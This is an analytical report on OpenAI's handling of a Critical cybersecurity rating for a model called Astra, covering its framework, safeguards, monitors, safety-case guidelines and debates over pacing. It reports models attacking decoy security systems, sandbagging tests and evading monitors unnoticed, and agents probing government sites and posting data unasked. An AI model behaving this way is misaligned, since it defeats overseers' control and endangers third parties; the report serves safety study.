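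Extending safeguards from release to training and testing is a rebuild. OpenAI announced this change on 18 August, twelve weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs and four weeks after it disclosed the attack. It changed its working rules first and promised to add the change to the Preparedness Framework later. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would cover a research model even if no one planned to release it.

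## Astra reaches a top tier whose safeguards had not been written

Only the highest level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical, required full safeguards throughout development, and OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it announced that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it released the model 27 days later.

### What the framework required at the Critical level

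In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI defined a Critical ability as one that creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many critical, well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity, without human help. Security researchers call these attacks zero-day exploits, because defenders have had no time to fix the flaw.
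- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a complete attack of a new kind against a well-protected target.

OpenAI feared that a single person could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or that someone could use it to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The framework lists the safeguards a model needs at the High level, but at the Critical level it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The appendix of example safeguards and the list of security controls cover only the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level.

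The halt ends when OpenAI specifies the standard. A separate rule then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or have anyone outside the company approve it.

Leaving the standard blank in April 2025 was reasonable because nobody knew which safeguards would be enough for such a model, and stopping is a safe default. Anthropic had taken a similar approach when it promised to define ASL-4 later. But a company that postpones this work has to do it when the model is finished or nearly finished, which is when a delay is most damaging.

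### How much warning OpenAI had

OpenAI had several signs that hacking ability was improving quickly.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag hacking challenges |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, GPT-5.3-Codex |
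| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI released Astra |

The two scores come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin said the risk had increased mainly because models could work for long periods. He added that this made repetitive attacks possible, but that any defended system would easily catch them. Eight months later, OpenAI was testing a model that could break into well-defended systems.

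The challenge scores were a useful warning about the High level, but OpenAI could not have used them to predict when a model would reach the Critical level. A model at 76 percent has only 24 points left to gain, and even a perfect score on artificial challenges would not show that it could defeat a well-protected real system.

But it did not need a date to write the missing standard. Almost sixteen months passed between version 2 and the August announcement, including six after the first High model. The December post described refusal training, monitoring, outside red-teamers and restricted access for security professionals, but only as safeguards for High models. The framework encouraged this narrow focus because it required staff to start work on a threshold's safeguards once a particular system appeared likely to cross that threshold, which left them only weeks when progress was this fast.

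### The evidence for the rating

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had tested Astra for only a few days when they concluded that it might be Critical. The company announced this the next day. Over the following weeks it gathered more evidence, which it summarised on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra used these flaws to run its own code much more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did, and it wrote far less text. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

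Experts then gave Astra harder targets. In a well-protected browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a person's computer when the browser opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the machine.

These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but they match the first condition only loosely. The condition refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. It also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI did not explain how much help the model got from the experts who led the tests. The company may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have applied the threshold cautiously. Either way, it risked rating the model's ability too high, which is safer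 than rating it too low.

### How OpenAI filled in the safeguards

OpenAI had to protect against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra itself acting harmfully. The second danger also existed during development, as the July attack on Hugging Face had shown, although Astra was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The rules called for isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

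Eleven days later, many research jobs were still paused while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with work on safety and alignment. In its August account, OpenAI said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

After the two-week pause that followed the July attack, OpenAI resumed smaller training runs under tighter controls but held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI described the larger runs as training for future versions of Astra, so holding them back slowed work on those versions but did not necessarily delay the model the company was about to release.

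For the release, OpenAI used several protections against misuse:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky.
- It kept the classifiers that it had added for GPT-5.6, which look for hacking abuse in the model's internal activity.
- It extended monitoring of high-risk users to patterns that spread over several conversations.
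- It limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to expand access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

To guard against misaligned actions, OpenAI added a monitor to all public uses of Astra that involve tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the company's programming interface ends. A model like Astra must also pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff may use it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

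These were substantial changes to make in less than four weeks, although OpenAI had begun some of them earlier, after the July attack. They went beyond the safeguards for previous High models, particularly by applying the misalignment monitor to customers' work.

### What the safety tests showed

OpenAI tested the refusals with requests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 percent.

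That is still a high failure rate for a Critical model if refusals are the only protection. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The release's safety therefore depended heavily on classifiers, account monitoring and access limits. OpenAI gave no comparable success rate for all the layers together in its 1 September post, and a new round of attempts to break the safeguards was still under way.

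Another test examined the model's own behaviour. Staff took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the July attack, and added decoys, which were parts of the surrounding security system that a model could attack instead of solving its task. They ran the models in a simulated environment, with safeguards either absent or only observing, and told them to develop exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

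OpenAI also tested both models on office tasks, starting just after its automatic reviewer had rejected an action. A model could stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command again or exploit a weak setting to avoid the reviewer. In these tests, Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, and the decoy test is good because it recreates a known failure. But OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of tests, which makes the result of zero less reassuring. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, for example, a model that attacked decoys 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of never doing so. At that rate, the roughly 1,200 agents involved in July would have made about 36 attempts.

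Astra might also have recognised the decoys as a test. Testers would normally look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, but OpenAI had found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test, when staff told it to, without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when staff asked it to carry out sabotage.

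OpenAI had some evidence from more ordinary work, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the monitors relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

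OpenAI answers that Astra evaded monitors mainly when staff told it to, and that OpenAI's alignment tests showed fewer violations overall. This supports the view that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards were adequate. The company introduced the monitor as a second layer in case alignment failed, and a misaligned model is the kind most likely to evade it.

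### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, but OpenAI's framework required it to "halt". OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest run four days before confirming the Critical rating.

OpenAI can defend itself on the framework's wording. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra had. The framework requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but does not clearly require it to stop work on them. Anthropic's version 2.2 was stricter on this point because it treated an uncertain result as crossing the threshold.

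Second, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. By 18 August, the company had defined new security requirements for research, and on 1 September it described the two dangers its safeguards had to cover. If those steps counted as specifying the standard, OpenAI had done so by the time it confirmed the rating, and the halt never had to begin.

This reading is possible, but it leaves the rule with little force. OpenAI published no document setting out a Critical standard or explaining how it differed from the High one. When it approved Astra, it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase the framework uses for High models. OpenAI had also expected, though not promised, to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, and it did not do so.

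OpenAI's approach is best described as patching the framework while using it. The company paused work, added safeguards and reported weaknesses it could have kept quiet, so calling the release a bypass would be unfair. The framework had always allowed the release of Critical models with adequate safeguards, although December's Axios report described them as unsafe for public release. But the framework gave almost no guidance on what those safeguards should be, so OpenAI was not simply following it. OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided that its own model met it, with a major product waiting.

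The word "halt" may also be hard to enforce. California requires developers to comply with their published frameworks, but OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law, so a regulator might struggle to treat every sentence of the Preparedness Framework as binding.

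Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks whether OpenAI is keeping the agreements it made when it restructured, objected to how the company decided when to resume training after only partial repairs. It argued that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI still has authority over such decisions, and cited early warning signs that the nonprofit's oversight was falling short.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A spokesperson replied that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, so they disagree mainly about whether a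 single team still exists. This matters because hacking ability, autonomy and hidden reasoning made Astra more dangerous in combination, so somebody had to assess them together.

### A second pause and safety cases for training runs

On 25 September, about three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents had found access keys for Department of Education data but obtained only public information. In another case, an agent took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

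The incidents show how long an AI company can take to find out what its agents have done. They are not evidence that the safeguards introduced in August had failed, because they dated from the summer. OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

Three days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI set out how developers should document the safety of a reinforcement learning run before starting or continuing it. The procedure works as follows, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

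1. The training team writes an argument that the run is safe. It covers how the company will train the model to behave well, how it will contain the model and how it will monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for gaps in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review both documents. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
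4. During the run, the system automatically pauses training if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.
5. If staff discover something that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately carry out a plan to pause every affected run.

The argument also has to rest on specific practices. Staff must check training data and repair faulty tasks that would reward cheating. They must track whether the model realises it is being tested and changes its behaviour, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. After a serious incident, investigators run experiments to find how the behaviour arose in training, and the company publishes the findings. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case.

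These guidelines correct several faults that the July attack exposed. On 27 June, on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert. Under the new rule, a training run would stop automatically if nobody responded. The plan to pause when an assumption fails is close to the dynamic safety case that engineers use in other industries. This plan would have covered the security incident of 5 July, provided OpenAI used the same rule for tests.

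The veto is a larger change, because version 2 of the framework gives the Safety Advisory Group only an advisory role. A veto would let the head of safety stop a run. But all the named reviewers work for OpenAI, and some are also responsible for the progress of its research. The guidelines make the auditors' job easier but don't give them a veto.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that safety cases in general may encourage motivated reasoning, because people asked to argue for safety may look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already want. The dissenting report offers some protection by giving a colleague the task of finding faults, as long as criticism does not harm that colleague's career. OpenAI also plans to make the senior leader in charge of each run answerable for its safety case in performance reviews, which gives that leader a personal reason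 to take criticism seriously.

At the end of September, OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally and expected to revise them. It was also working on a framework to turn them into formal rules.

### The November account and the promised rewrite

On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains its models in environments with no internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. For research work in general, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

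The 35 seconds start at the stop order, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. A faster stop saves little time if the monitor takes half an hour to raise the alarm, as the August rules allowed. The automatic stop is the more important improvement because it removes the wait for a person in the case that mattered most in July.

By then OpenAI had been promising a new Preparedness Framework for three months. In August, it told reporters that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, Axios reported. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers training as well as release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, although in the meantime it released Astra, issued the guidelines for training and described its current safeguards.

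The delay is partly understandable because OpenAI was changing its methods every few weeks, and a framework written in August would already have needed revision. But version 2 also leaves the safeguards unspecified at the Critical level in biology and in AI self-improvement. If a model reaches either threshold before OpenAI rewrites the framework, staff will again have to specify the safeguards while the model is on hold. Isolation and monitoring will help in both areas, but they would not stop a customer from using a model to design a new pathogen.

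On 1 December, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a series of thresholds for all leading developers. At each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as one measure. Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping. But OpenAI did not specify the level of the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it, just as it had not specified the safeguards for the Critical level.

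### Whether safety cases should set the pace

OpenAI's proposal is part of a wider debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining joint action by the leading companies with government measures. One popular idea is to let safety cases determine the speed, so that a company continues only if its case is convincing.

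Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a research group, opposes this for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a version in which outside auditors can halt development if they find a company's case for releasing a model unconvincing.

His first objection is that the rule acts too late and covers too little. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is unwise even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company can also create danger without releasing anything, for example if a hostile state steals its research methods. Other companies and countries also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, but slowing down now shows that a company is serious.

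Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. He expects dangerous development to continue "with a stamp of approval". He also worries that regulators could favour some companies, that a pause could last so long that an adversary takes the lead, and that companies might avoid running hacking tests in which their models could behave badly.

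As a stopgap, Westover prefers limits that don't require judging a particular model. A government could forbid companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for that research. Companies would use the time to improve their security and alignment, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk, and governments would seek an international agreement.

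Part of the first objection does not apply to OpenAI's guidelines, because they require a safety case before and during training and cover containment as well as the model's behaviour. Theft of research methods remains a problem, because containing a model does not stop spies from stealing them. Astra also supports the point about braking distance, since OpenAI had six months between its first High model and a possible Critical one and still had to specify the safeguards in the last few weeks.

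The best reply to the second objection is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, an honest reviewer will reject the case and development will stop. The weakness is therefore in the choice of reviewer, which governments can help address. Buhl and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments help build up independent reviewers and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. Even an unsuccessful case can be useful. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Writing such arguments made him consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

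This reply depends on reviewers who can say no, and OpenAI's guidelines do not yet provide for any from outside the company. The record from August and September is mixed. OpenAI held back its largest run until it had set higher standards for the training environment, so a demand for evidence did slow it down. But it judged its own evidence, and it was training at full scale again within three weeks of finding that Astra might be Critical.

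Westover's limits would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a model's age more easily than an argument about its alignment. They would also be less precise, because they treat well-contained and careless training runs the same way. A six-month rule for AI research would probably not have prevented the July attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Someone would still have had to ask whether that test was safe. Westover accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace of development, so governments could use a simple limit to gain time and require safety cases for the work that continues under it.
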